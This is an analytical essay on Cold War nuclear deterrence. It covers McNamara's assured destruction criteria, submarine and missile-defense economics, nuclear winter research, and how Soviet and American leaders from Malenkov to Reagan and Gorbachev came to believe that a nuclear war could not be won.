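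The usual figures are a little lower, at 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarizes the reasoning, as later explained by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon office that made the estimates. The first 100 one-megaton warheads to arrive would kill 15 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 59 percent of industry. Another 100 would raise those figures to 21 and 72 percent. Beyond that, each additional warhead would do less and less damage for its cost, because the largest cities and factories would already be gone.

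So McNamara set the standard near the point where more weapons stopped adding much damage. He did not base it on evidence of how many deaths Soviet leaders would accept. The standard was also useful in budget arguments, because a force that has to destroy cities can be much smaller than one that has to destroy every enemy missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* quotes William Kaufmann, an adviser to McNamara, who later called it "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily". Some officials thought even McNamara's program was too big. The State Department's *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963) argued that fewer missiles would be enough.

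Keith Payne, a critic of the formula, objects in a Brookings paper (2012) that it gave a very hard question an answer with only the appearance of mathematical precision. He is right about the precision, since the threat of losing Moscow alone might have deterred a Soviet leader, and in some circumstances perhaps no threat would have. Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen described one such circumstance in RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959). Soviet leaders might choose to strike even if it meant losing 10 million people, if they thought waiting would lead to far more deaths. The amount of damage that deters a government therefore depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. A threat of 37 million deaths is a powerful reason to keep the peace, but a weaker one for a leader who believes war is about to start anyway.

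### Submarines, missile defenses and accurate missiles

The best way to protect a retaliatory force was to hide it at sea. In the 1960s each American Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles, and most of the missiles were underwater at any time. McNamara's memorandum to Johnson compared the cost of these missiles with that of the Minuteman, which sat in silos on land. The figures are in millions of dollars over ten years for each thousand pounds of payload:

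| | In the inventory | Working after a light Soviet attack | Working after a heavy Soviet attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II (land) | 4.5 | 6.9 | 62.0 |
| Polaris A-3 (submarine) | 14.2 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

Land-based Minuteman missiles were much cheaper to buy than submarine missiles. But a heavy attack would destroy most of the land missiles, making the cost per surviving missile very high, while the cost per surviving submarine missile would not change. A government with submarines can also wait out an ambiguous warning, since it will not lose them by waiting.

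Submarines also reassure the rival if their missiles can hit a city but are not accurate enough to hit a silo. Schelling called a weapon that can hurt only people "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by using it first. He compared the arrangement to the old custom of distrustful rulers exchanging hostages, except that each side could now hold the other's population hostage without moving anyone. He thought Americans should hope that their own search for a way to detect submarines would fail, as long as the Soviet search failed too. The Navy kept searching, and McNamara noted in the memorandum that its encouraging prospects might discourage the Soviets from putting their missiles at sea.

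A missile shield over cities can threaten a rival even though it is meant to save lives, because it helps most when its owner strikes first. If country B can shoot down 150 warheads, its shield makes little difference when country A attacks first with 2,000. But if B attacks first and leaves A with only 200, the shield stops three-quarters of A's retaliation. A therefore has reason to fear the shield whatever B intends. A defense that protects only missile silos does not have this effect, because it preserves the ability to retaliate instead of blocking retaliation.

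McNamara expected the Soviets to respond to American missile defenses by building more missiles. His staff compared two programs of missile, air and civil defense, with investment costs of about $10 billion and $20 billion beyond existing plans. The Soviets could restore their ability to retaliate with 200 new mobile missiles against the first program or 650 against the second, spending about as much as the United States in each case. Both countries would have spent heavily and ended up about where they started. This was part of the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defenses.

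Accurate missiles with several warheads are a more direct threat to a country's ability to retaliate. Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 missiles each, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo. If every missile has one warhead, B can destroy half of A's missiles by firing all of its own, which leaves A with 500 and B with none. If every missile has six warheads, B needs to fire only half its missiles to aim three warheads at each of A's silos. That leaves A with about 125 missiles and B with 500. A could still retaliate terribly, since its 125 missiles would carry 750 warheads. But striking first now gives a large advantage, and both governments would know that in a crisis.

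In 1966 McNamara considered a worst case in which the Soviets built an extensive missile defense and put six accurate warheads on each of their largest missiles. With 150 of those missiles, they could have aimed 900 warheads at America's 1,000 Minutemen and used the missile defense against whatever survived. He thought this unlikely, and he thought American submarines alone could retaliate adequately if the Soviets had the warheads but not the missile defense. But in the same memorandum he recommended multiple warheads for American missiles to get through Soviet defenses, and the Soviets had to plan for those.

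### Ruin without retaliation

In the account so far, an attacker is ruined only if its victim can strike back. In 1983 the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco and four colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to bring land temperatures well below freezing, an effect they called nuclear winter. If they were right, an attacker could starve even if it destroyed all of its enemy's weapons and suffered no retaliation. Scientists now call this "self-assured destruction" (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*).

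The nuclear winter hypothesis depends on a chain of events. The explosions must set off very large fires, and the fires must produce a lot of black soot that rises into the stratosphere. Rain and other processes remove soot fairly quickly lower down, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years, blocking sunlight. Crops then fail even in countries that had nothing to do with the war.

Large studies later in the 1980s predicted less cooling than the most extreme earlier estimates, but still enough to be catastrophic after a major war. In 2007 researchers found that even the smaller American and Russian arsenals of the time could cause as much cooling as the last ice age. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues used newer climate models for what Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* calls a replay of the 1983 study. They again found a nuclear winter, assuming that 150 million tons of soot reached the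 upper atmosphere.

That assumption is the main point of dispute. Scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories doubt that so much soot would rise so high, and think severe climate effects are unlikely. Ross attributes much of the disagreement to institutions, since the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture and university scientists have often opposed one. These institutional differences may explain why each group chose its questions, but they do not resolve how high the smoke would rise.

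The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the evidence at the request of Congress but did no modeling. It found especially large uncertainties about how modern cities would burn and what the fires would emit. It also noted that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries have today, and that some assumed a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. There is much more agreement that the world would cool substantially if enough soot reached the stratosphere.

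New research still points to severe effects. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports that Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal and her team found that such a war could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. Brian Toon, one of Turco's original co-authors, puts possible deaths from the explosions in the hundreds of millions. In the abstract of his lecture *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), at Stanford's CISAC, he says that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, but that these deaths are hard to predict. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

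An attacker that burned a hundred cities today therefore could not be sure of escaping the consequences, even if nobody fired back. The case is weaker for a small attack, or one on missile silos far from any city, because less would burn. Nuclear winter cannot explain why the superpowers held back in the 1960s and 1970s, since nobody had proposed it yet, but the prospect of retaliation already meant that both sides would lose a nuclear war.

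### A condition that planners tried to escape

Mutual assured destruction can mean a physical condition, in which each side could destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, or a policy of accepting that condition and buying weapons accordingly. The United States often lived under the condition while rejecting the policy.

In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the United States to come out of a nuclear exchange with enough power left "to impose our will upon the enemy", as their chairman wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* (1961). *Deterrence* (2015), by the political theorist S. M. Amadae, shows that this ambition outlasted the arrival of secure Soviet forces. It describes American war plans that included many Soviet military targets from 1962 on, even when assured destruction was the declared policy. In 1974 Richard Nixon ordered plans for limited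 nuclear strikes. In 1980 Jimmy Carter, who had come to office hoping to reduce nuclear arsenals, signed a directive to prepare for a nuclear war that might last weeks or months.

This history supports the serious objection that mutual destruction may have existed only in theorists' models. The people who would have fought the war did not treat it as a disaster that nobody could win.

But planning to win a nuclear war did not make winning possible. The Department of Defense's own study, *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, concluded that even a substantially larger American missile force would fail to destroy most of an opponent's missiles if they were well protected and dispersed. The study went on to suggest improvements, including a nuclear land mine, delivered by missile, to pin down Soviet missiles in their silos. Amadae herself treats assured destruction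 as a fact that strategists chose to ignore. The limited plans even relied on it. They would have spared some targets at first so that the United States could threaten to destroy them later, which works only if American weapons survive that long.

The objection does show that the physical condition could not restrain anyone by itself. It would not have deterred a leader who wrongly believed he could win. Some scholars also argue that the condition was never as secure as it looked, because technology kept improving the odds that a disarming strike would succeed. A Federation of American Scientists study calls such a strike "essentially hopeless" against thousands of Russian weapons, but perhaps less so against a much smaller arsenal.

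### Using the weapons and building more of them

The two sides had to make two different choices: whether to use their weapons and whether to build more. The fear of shared catastrophe bears on both, but with very different force. We can measure the difference with condition one from the previous section. If the rival holds back and the prize is again worth 10, the catastrophe has to be this bad:

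| Choice | Chance that it leads to catastrophe | *C* needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a first strike against survivable forces | 95 percent | 0.5 |
| Build more weapons | 1 percent | 990 |
| Build more weapons | 0.1 percent | 9,990 |

These probabilities are only illustrations, but the gap is so large that the exact values hardly matter. A first strike would almost certainly lead to ruin, and quickly, so even a fairly small loss is enough to rule it out. Building another hundred missiles might make war slightly more likely some years later. The prize for building is smaller than the prize for winning a war, but if it is worth 1 instead of 10, the middle threshold falls to 99, which is still nearly 200 times the threshold for a first strike.

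When both sides' forces can survive a first strike, a state gains little by striking first, even if it suspects that its rival is about to attack, so neither needs trust or a treaty to hold back from using its weapons. But a state that stops building weapons while its rival continues may eventually lose its second-strike capability, which made restraint safe. It therefore has a reason to keep building until it can be sure that its rival has stopped. Fear of nuclear war can strengthen that reason, because more weapons seem to be insurance against it.

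In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, given in San Francisco on September 18, 1967, McNamara said that attacking the United States would mean "the certainty of suicide". He said 400 American weapons would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200. He defended the surplus by arguing that security required planning for the worst plausible case, and promised to strengthen the forces further if necessary, whatever the Soviets intended.

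## How leaders came to believe that neither side could win

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, but this could restrain only leaders who believed it, and their beliefs did not closely match what the weapons could do. Some leaders expected a war to ruin everyone years before the Soviet Union could have destroyed the United States, and some officials went on planning for victory long after it had gained that ability.

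Both sides have to believe that neither can win, and each needs some evidence that the other believes it too, because a government that fears catastrophe may still race against a rival that does not. In 1954 the heads of the Soviet and American governments expressed nearly the same belief within five months of each other, but neither could rely on the other to hold it.

### Malenkov's speech

Soviet doctrine under Stalin held that capitalism would keep producing wars and that socialism would win them. After Stalin died in March 1953, power passed to a small group that included premier Georgy Malenkov, party leader Nikita Khrushchev and foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov. In a speech that August, Malenkov announced that the country had the hydrogen bomb. The British ambassador, A. Gascoigne, found some comfort in the speech and told London that Malenkov had at least denied that a drift toward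 a third world war was inevitable (Gascoigne, 1953, *Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union, A. Gascoigne*).

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, three times what its designers had predicted. Fallout covered 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew. On March 12, Malenkov said in an election speech that a war fought with modern weapons "would mean the end of world civilization". TIME's *Facing the Facts* reported that this was news to Russians, whose leaders had told them for years that a new war would destroy only the capitalist world.

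Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok, writing in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), describe a secret warning from the same month. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, and three other senior physicists drafted an article arguing that defense against hydrogen bombs was practically impossible. They estimated that about a hundred such bombs could end life on Earth, which greatly overstated the danger. The minister in charge of the project sent the draft to Khrushchev on April 1 and suggested publishing it under the names of scientists who did not work on weapons. The article never appeared, presumably because Khrushchev or Molotov stopped it.

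Smirnov and Zubok suggest that Malenkov may have known the physicists' argument before he spoke. He cannot have read the finished draft, because it mentions two American hydrogen bomb tests that spring, and the second took place on March 27, after his speech. The article gives the bomb's designers much of the credit for enlightening the politicians, a claim that calls for some caution because Smirnov himself helped design Soviet hydrogen bombs.

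Malenkov soon reversed his position. After Khrushchev and Molotov attacked him at a party Central Committee meeting in April, he publicly declared that the Soviet Union would crush any atomic attack "by the same weapons" and that capitalism would collapse.

### The price of admitting the danger

On January 31, 1955, the Central Committee voted to remove Malenkov as premier. In its decree, the committee called his March statement "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". It also blamed him for the poor state of agriculture, for favoring consumer goods over heavy industry, and for his long alliance with Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief whom his colleagues had arrested and executed in 1953. Malenkov protested that the others had looked at the speech before he gave it. But Khrushchev and Molotov evidently expected the charge about the speech to hurt him in front of several hundred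 party officials.

Molotov argued that communists had no reason to exist except to overthrow capitalism, according to the record in the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955). Smirnov and Zubok quote him asking why anyone should build socialism if a war would kill everybody, and saying it would be better to supply people with coffins now. He was also annoyed that the idea had spread. Palmiro Togliatti, the leader of the Italian communists, had repeated it ten days earlier, and Soviet editors had reluctantly printed a similar warning by the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie.

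On February 8 Khrushchev told party members in the Soviet legislature that a war would end capitalism, not civilization, and would expand Soviet borders. He worried that talk like Malenkov's would hurt morale, saying that it "cannot mobilize but demobilize people", according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955). In the same speech he promised that heavy industry would keep its priority over consumer goods. That promise was connected to his worry about morale, since it is harder to ask people to go without consumer goods for the sake of heavy industry if the weapons it produces cannot win a war.

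Snyder (1988), in *The Gorbachev Revolution*, explains more broadly why such talk was unwelcome. Stalin's crash industrialization had created a militant party and a huge military industry, and both had developed amid constant warnings of foreign attack. By the late 1940s, in Snyder's account, they were exaggerating the threat to protect their own position. If he is right, Malenkov's sentence threatened budgets and careers as well as doctrine.

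Another argument, about bargaining, is harder to dismiss. The Central Committee warned that the Soviet Union's enemies were counting on "atomic blackmail" and that frightened people would be easier to intimidate. Khrushchev told the January meeting that he had been afraid in 1953, when Winston Churchill was pressing for a summit, that Malenkov would take fright and surrender. In a game of chicken, everyone expects the driver who is known to fear a crash to swerve. The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States in 1955, so a Soviet leader could understand the danger and still have good reason to deny it.

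### What Khrushchev changed in 1956

After defeating Malenkov, Khrushchev moved toward Malenkov's view. In February 1956, at the party's Twentieth Congress, he dropped the doctrine that another world war was inevitable in favor of "peaceful coexistence."

Khrushchev did not adopt Malenkov's sentence, though. He argued that war had become avoidable because the socialist countries were now strong enough to deter it, and he still maintained that capitalism would perish if it started one. The new doctrine committed the party to the claim that war could be avoided, but not to the stronger claim that nobody could win it. This made it easier to accept at home, because party members could stop expecting war and still expect victory, and could credit the change to Soviet strength instead of fear.

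Smirnov and Zubok cannot tell whether Khrushchev had believed his own criticism of Malenkov or had only used it to discredit a competitor. In either case, the political consequences of admitting the danger depended on who admitted it. In June 1957 Molotov attacked Khrushchev for telling *The New York Times* that international tension came down to relations between the Soviet Union and the United States. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's ally, replied that the choice between war and peace now depended on the powers that had the hydrogen bomb. Molotov had tried to overthrow Khrushchev that month but lost his own post. By then Khrushchev had the votes. He had also learned to speak of the two countries' equal responsibility for the world's fate, which appealed to his listeners' pride more than warnings of annihilation did.

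American analysts could find evidence in this record for almost any view of what Soviet leaders feared. A Soviet premier had said that war would end civilization, then taken it back and lost his job. His successor in power said that war was avoidable but that communism would win if it came.

### Eisenhower's private conclusions

In July 1954 the South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, came to the White House to ask for help in reunifying Korea, by force if necessary. Dwight Eisenhower told him that "atomic war will destroy civilization" and that the survivors would need dictators just to feed them, according to his press secretary's record of the meeting, *Hagerty Diary, July 27, 1954*. The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, had used almost the same words in March but took them back in April.

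A year later, at a summit in Geneva, Eisenhower talked privately with Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defense minister, whom he knew from the Second World War. Eisenhower said that even scientists could not tell what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded in a month. Zhukov answered that one could imagine the effect on the atmosphere if the United States dropped 300 or 400 bombs and the Soviet Union replied in kind. The previous September, Zhukov had supervised an exercise in which 44,000 soldiers staged a mock battle at a site where a plane had just dropped an atomic bomb.

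In memoirs that Smirnov and Zubok quote, Khrushchev recalled that the summit had convinced him once again that the West feared the Soviet Union as much as the Soviets feared the West. In a stag hunt, each side most needs to know that the other is also afraid, because a frightened rival has less reason to attack. But Khrushchev also saw the West's fear as an opportunity. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, Moscow reminded Britain and France that Soviet rockets could reach them, and his colleagues boasted afterward that the threat had decided Egypt's fate.

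Eisenhower set out his reasoning most clearly in an April 1956 letter to the publisher Richard Simon. War implies a contest, he wrote, and once the outlook is close to "destruction of the enemy and suicide for ourselves", it no longer matters so much which side has more weapons. Yet he also prepared for such a war. In January 1956, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), his advisers argued about whether to stockpile metals and other materials for a three-year war or a five-year one. Eisenhower complained that none of them had gone into a quiet room and thought about what a thermonuclear war would really be like. He then insisted on planning for five years, saying that even if the United States won, its ports would be in ruins and it might not be able to import anything for three or four years.

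The government's secret estimates were slower to rule out an American advantage. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) reproduces summaries of yearly studies by a small staff that worked for the National Security Council. Its findings changed over five years:

| Study | Estimated result of a nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 1958 | 50 million Americans dead and 196 million people in the communist countries, with the "balance of strength" favoring the United States |
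| 1959 | 60 million Americans and 96 million Russians dead, with greater industrial damage in the Soviet Union |
| 1962 | American strategic forces still superior afterward |
| 1963 | Very severe damage and high casualties on both sides, even if the United States struck first |

After the 1958 briefing, Eisenhower said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure and saw no sense in planning to pulverize the whole Soviet Union. He then asked for a study of which targets would best deter Moscow, which led to the first comprehensive American nuclear war plan. The staff did not find until 1963, nine years after Eisenhower's talk with Rhee, that neither side had an advantage. Kennedy called the result a "nuclear stalemate".

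Some writers doubt that Eisenhower's horror of war mattered much. Common Dreams' *The Real Eisenhower* (2008) quotes him as saying that "he would rather be atomized than communized". Chernus, in *Apocalypse Management*, argues that he never sought a real reconciliation with Moscow and always assumed that the enemy was bent on destroying the United States. This evidence is compatible with his horror of war, because a leader may think a nuclear war would be ruinous and still think defeat would be as bad. In terms of the earlier model, Eisenhower gave enormous values to both catastrophe, *C*, and losing, *L*, so his fear of catastrophe did not lead him to stop competing.

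The Soviets also had trouble believing Eisenhower. In December 1953 he warned the United Nations about the nuclear danger and proposed that the nuclear powers share their fissile material for peaceful uses. Kurchatov and his colleagues wrote their draft article partly as a reply. They were as alarmed as he was but concluded that his proposal was meant to disorient world opinion. They had a technical reason for suspicion, since a civilian reactor also makes plutonium for bombs, but their reaction shows that a public warning from a rival does little to prove the rival's sincerity.

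### Mao's answer

In November 1957, Mao Zedong told a meeting of the leaders of the world's communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity. He said that the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would become socialist, and the population would recover in a few years.

Mao granted that hundreds of millions would die in a nuclear war, but he said one side would still come out ahead. The prospect of mutual ruin cannot deter a leader who really believes this, however accurate his information about the weapons. China had no nuclear weapons in 1957, but it was the Soviet Union's most important ally and could have drawn the Soviets into a war.

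Mao may not have meant it literally. He had called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" since 1946, and he had good reason to persuade stronger powers that they could not frighten him. After China tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first and built only a small arsenal. But before that, other governments had to take his words into account, and in July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action to stop the Chinese program. A leader who says he does not fear catastrophe may gain some leverage, but he can also give rivals a reason to strike while they still can.

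### How the Cuban crisis changed both leaders

When Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, he and Kennedy already knew what a nuclear war would do. In July 1961 Kennedy had heard a briefing on a hypothetical war that killed at least 48 million Americans. He remarked to his secretary of state, possibly after this briefing, "And we call ourselves the human race." But the two leaders had not yet learned how quickly they could lose control of events.

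On October 26, four days after Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, Khrushchev wrote to him that if war broke out, neither of them would have the power to stop it. He compared the two governments to people pulling on the ends of a knotted rope, who tighten the knot until nobody can untie it. The next day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Another American plane strayed over Soviet territory, and American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

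Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to remove the missiles. Kennedy replied that developments had been approaching a point where events "could have become unmanageable". Khrushchev wrote on October 30 that some good had come of the crisis, because people had felt the threat of thermonuclear war more directly. The same day, he answered Fidel Castro, who had urged him to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded Cuba. Khrushchev told Castro that this would have started a thermonuclear world war.

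The crisis therefore changed the leaders' estimate of the probability of catastrophe more than their estimate of its size. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president later put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two. In the earlier model, a catastrophe with a 1% chance has to be worse than 990 to justify holding back, but one with a one-in-three chance only has to be worse than 20. Two leaders who came to see their usual methods as that dangerous had reason to give them up, even if they had learned nothing new about the damage hydrogen bombs could do.

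On June 10, 1963, Kennedy made the change public in a speech at American University. He asked Americans to reexamine their attitude toward the Soviet Union and said that total war made no sense when great powers had "relatively invulnerable nuclear forces". Nuclear powers, he said, had to avoid confrontations that left an opponent to choose between a humiliating retreat and nuclear war. He also announced new talks on a test ban and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. Soviet newspapers printed the whole speech. Eisenhower had told Rhee and Zhukov much the same thing in private, but Kennedy said it publicly, where his domestic opponents could hear him and Moscow could see him taking the risk. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban within two months.

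It is hard to show that the crisis changed what Khrushchev believed and not just what he found convenient. *Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate honors thesis, tries to separate the two by comparing his policy in each year from 1955 to 1963 with rival explanations, including the balance of nuclear forces, the quarrel with China and domestic politics. Weil concludes that leaders are most likely to revise their beliefs after a "formative event", in this case Cuba. The conclusion is plausible, but Khrushchev was still behind in missiles and falling out with Mao after October 1962, so he had other reasons to want calmer relations with Washington. He had also been interested in limiting nuclear tests before the crisis, and had announced a unilateral halt in March 1958.

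The crisis also gave Soviet leaders a reason to arm. In the same *Bulletin*, the historian William Burr reviews a once-secret Pentagon history that treats their retreat as a catalyst for the large missile program that followed. Soviet leaders could reasonably decide both to avoid another such confrontation and to be better armed if one came.

### The war scare of 1983

By the early 1980s both governments had again grown much more suspicious of each other. Since 1981 the KGB had been running an operation to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and proposed a missile defense that might one day weaken a Soviet retaliatory strike. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

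In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the American Air Force general in charge of intelligence in Europe, noticed unusual activity and decided not to raise his own side's alert level, which was fortunate if the Soviets really were afraid.

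It is still disputed how much Soviet leaders feared an attack during Able Archer, the NATO exercise of November 1983. American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board criticized that conclusion and wrote that the United States might have unintentionally placed relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones, who published a collection of documents on the exercise in 2016, also thinks the danger was real. The historian Mark Kramer disagrees, as does Simon Miles in his 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Both found little in Soviet and East European records to suggest that the leadership expected an attack that week.

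The alert in Germany and Poland is fairly well documented, but the evidence that Soviet leaders came close to striking first is thin. Much of the alarming account came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He knew what Moscow was telling its officers to look for, but he did not know what the Politburo thought. He said the officers dutifully reported signs of war they did not believe in. Still, a government does not normally ask its spies to look for preparations for a surprise attack unless someone senior takes the possibility seriously.

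Judging by Reagan's own account, the Able Archer exercise was one influence among several. On November 18, 1983, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them the United States had no such intention. In his memoirs he recalled being surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. But the memoirs do not name Able Archer, and the detailed reports about Soviet alarm reached him only in 1984. In October 1983 he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him greatly depressed. Later that autumn the Pentagon briefed him on its war plan. He wrote that some people there still thought a nuclear war was winnable, and that he thought they were crazy.

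Reagan had been saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" since April 1982, a year and a half before the Able Archer exercise. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had said in 1981 that counting on victory in a nuclear war was dangerous madness. So Able Archer cannot have taught either government that nuclear war was unwinnable. Reagan seems to have learned around 1983 that the Soviets might be arming out of fear. If that was true, the two countries were closer to a stag hunt than he had supposed, and reassurance might work.

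### The Geneva statement

In November 1985 Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, in Geneva. Their joint statement repeated Reagan's sentence about nuclear war almost word for word and added that neither side would seek military superiority. Because each leader had now endorsed the belief that neither side could win in front of the other and the world, it became close to common knowledge, which two separate speeches could not have achieved.

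Signing the sentence required little of either leader, and both countries kept their war plans and weapons. Even a leader who still hoped to win a nuclear war could have signed it. The sentence was more useful inside each government, where an official who argued for a plan to win now had to contradict his own leader. In Moscow this reversed the situation of 1955, when the official who said nobody could win was contradicting the party line.

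Snyder, writing in 1988, attributed Gorbachev's freedom to do this mainly to changes at home. Gorbachev was trying to break the power of the old party and military-industrial interests because they blocked economic reform. He drew much of his support from educated professionals, who wanted lower military spending and stable relations with the West. He told Soviet television viewers that there could be "no genuine security unless it is equal for all". On this account, fear of catastrophe only partly explains the change, and a Soviet leader with a healthier economy might have felt the same fear but done less about it. Snyder also warned that parts of the new thinking were fragile and might not survive if Washington failed to respond.

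### What they learned, and from whom

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) finds that the U.S. and Soviet governments learned from their nuclear experience to different degrees in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the difficulty of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the design of each side's deterrent forces. By 1963 both governments understood what the weapons could do and how easily a crisis could escalate out of control, but they were much further from agreeing about which missiles were dangerous and who should give them up.

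Concern for relative gains would produce this pattern, because a lesson about preventing accidental war gives neither side an advantage, while a lesson about force structure usually implies that one side must scrap a weapon the other dislikes. The main weakness of the idea of learning is that writers can apply the term to any policy they approve of. Soviet officials who concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that they needed more missiles were also learning from it.

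Scientists carried some of these lessons between the two countries. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a small community of American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control in the late 1950s and brought it into Kennedy's government. He argued that they then passed it to Soviet colleagues, partly through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met. Matthew Evangelista traced such contacts into the Gorbachev years in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He found that the centralized Soviet system gave scientists few ways to influence policy, but that a receptive top leader could quickly turn their ideas into policy.

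The experience of the Soviet physicists supports Evangelista's point. They could give a leader facts and good arguments, but he chose when to act on them. In 1954 Kurchatov's warning reached Khrushchev in the middle of a power struggle and had no effect. In 1957 Kurchatov asked Andrei Sakharov to write about radiation from nuclear explosions. Sakharov estimated that each megaton tested might kill 10,000 people over several thousand years. Khrushchev, now secure in power, discussed the work with Kurchatov twice and in 1958 personally approved its publication for foreign readers. Three years later he ordered the test of a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded, which Sakharov had helped to design.

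### Whether it took a near miss

Malenkov and Eisenhower both decided that nuclear war would destroy civilization, though neither had come close to fighting one. They had hydrogen bomb test results and advisers who could do the calculations. Reagan had reached his conclusion by 1982. So leaders did not need a near miss to understand how bad a nuclear war would be.

The Cuban missile crisis may have been necessary to change how leaders behaved. Smirnov and Zubok argue that politicians understood the essentials of nuclear war by the mid-1950s, and that this at first made the confrontation worse, until Cuba sobered both sides. Khrushchev had threatened Britain and France over Suez and the Western powers over Berlin while knowing what a war would do. He seems to have assumed that he could control the risk. In October 1962 he and Kennedy saw it slip out of their control, and afterward they were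 more careful with each other. In principle a leader could learn from a war game or a report on false alarms that the risk can get out of control, but neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev learned it that way.

Two episodes are too few to show that a near miss is required, especially since historians disagree about whether the second was a near miss. Leaders also don't reliably learn caution from near misses. Some American officials concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that firmness and superior forces had worked, which is an argument for doing the same thing again. We can study only the crises that ended without a nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev learned their lesson from a crisis that Kennedy himself thought had at least a one in three chance of ending in war.

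## Why the fear produced some agreements and not others

In the summer of 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link and to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted a complete ban, but they did not agree to stop testing underground. Their fear of war was the same for all three issues, so it cannot explain why they settled two and not the third.

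The American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* credits the Cuban missile crisis with the first impetus for true nuclear arms control. The crisis sped up the test ban, but those talks had begun in 1958, and the two countries had failed to reach a far more ambitious agreement in 1946. Four things varied between attempts: what each side feared, how much an honest state would lose if the other cheated, how each could check on the other, and which kinds of competition an agreement would still allow.

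### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States, told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". He also warned that terror alone had never stopped anyone from using a weapon (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with the uranium mines. Violators would face punishment that no great power could veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

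Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, and only then discuss controls.

Each plan required the other side to give up its protection first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to halt their bomb project and open their mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some. A state that complied when its rival did not would have been left without atomic weapons against a rival that had them.

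The American monopoly made the bargain harder still. In September 1944, before the first bomb was finished, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who were overseeing American wartime research, estimated that another country could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. That gave the United States a reason to trade away its monopoly while it was worth something, but a Soviet leader who made the same estimate could wait for the monopoly to end.

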